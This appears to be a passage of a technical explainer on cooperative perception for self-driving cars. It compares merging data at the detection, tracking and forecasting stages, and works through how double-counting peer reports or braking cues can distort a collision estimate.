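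After detection, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, and a prediction network uses them to forecast where each object will go. An error at one stage becomes part of the input to the next. For example, if the tracker confuses two cars, the forecast is based on a mixture of their past movements.

Wan and colleagues compared merging data from a car and a roadside unit at each of these stages. Under their main measure, forecast mAP, a result is correct only if the detection is within 2 metres of the true position and the forecast for three seconds later is within 4 metres.

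| What the agents merge | Forecast mAP for cars (%) | Average message size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, car alone | 4.9 | 0 |
| Nothing, roadside unit alone | 9.8 | 0 |
| Detections | 10.3 | 346 bytes |
| Tracks | 12.2 | 406 bytes |
| Forecasts | 9.7 | 4,004 bytes |

Merging finished forecasts doubled the car's own score but did no better than the roadside unit alone, and it required about ten times as much data as merging tracks. Wan and colleagues explain that averaging forecasts cannot repair tracks already broken. The differences between the stages are small, though, and all the scores are low.

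They also built a system that detects objects and forecasts their movement in a single network. It scored 14.2 for the car alone and up to 14.9 with shared data. Its average position error was about 3.5 metres, compared with 14 to 19 metres for the system with separate stages. They conclude that the staged system did poorly mainly because errors accumulated. This is plausible, but the two systems also use different forecasting networks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The tests did not include a planner.

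A calculation with CoSel's threshold, a 0.7 probability of avoiding a collision, shows how double counting could change a driving decision. Suppose the probability that a pedestrian is behind a van is initially 0.5, and any pedestrian there would step into the car's path. A peer with a partial view reports seeing nobody, which lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 0.35. The probability of avoiding a collision is then 0.65, so the car slows down. If a second peer repeats this report and the car counts it as new evidence, the estimated probability of a pedestrian falls to 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.65²), or about 0.22. The estimated probability of avoiding a collision rises to 0.78, so the car drives on.

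Errors can also spread through driving behaviour. If one car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, the car behind correctly detects the braking and may take it as evidence of a hazard ahead. If the first car's false report then arrives by radio, it seems to confirm the hazard. Labels on messages would not reveal that both pieces of evidence come from the same mistake.
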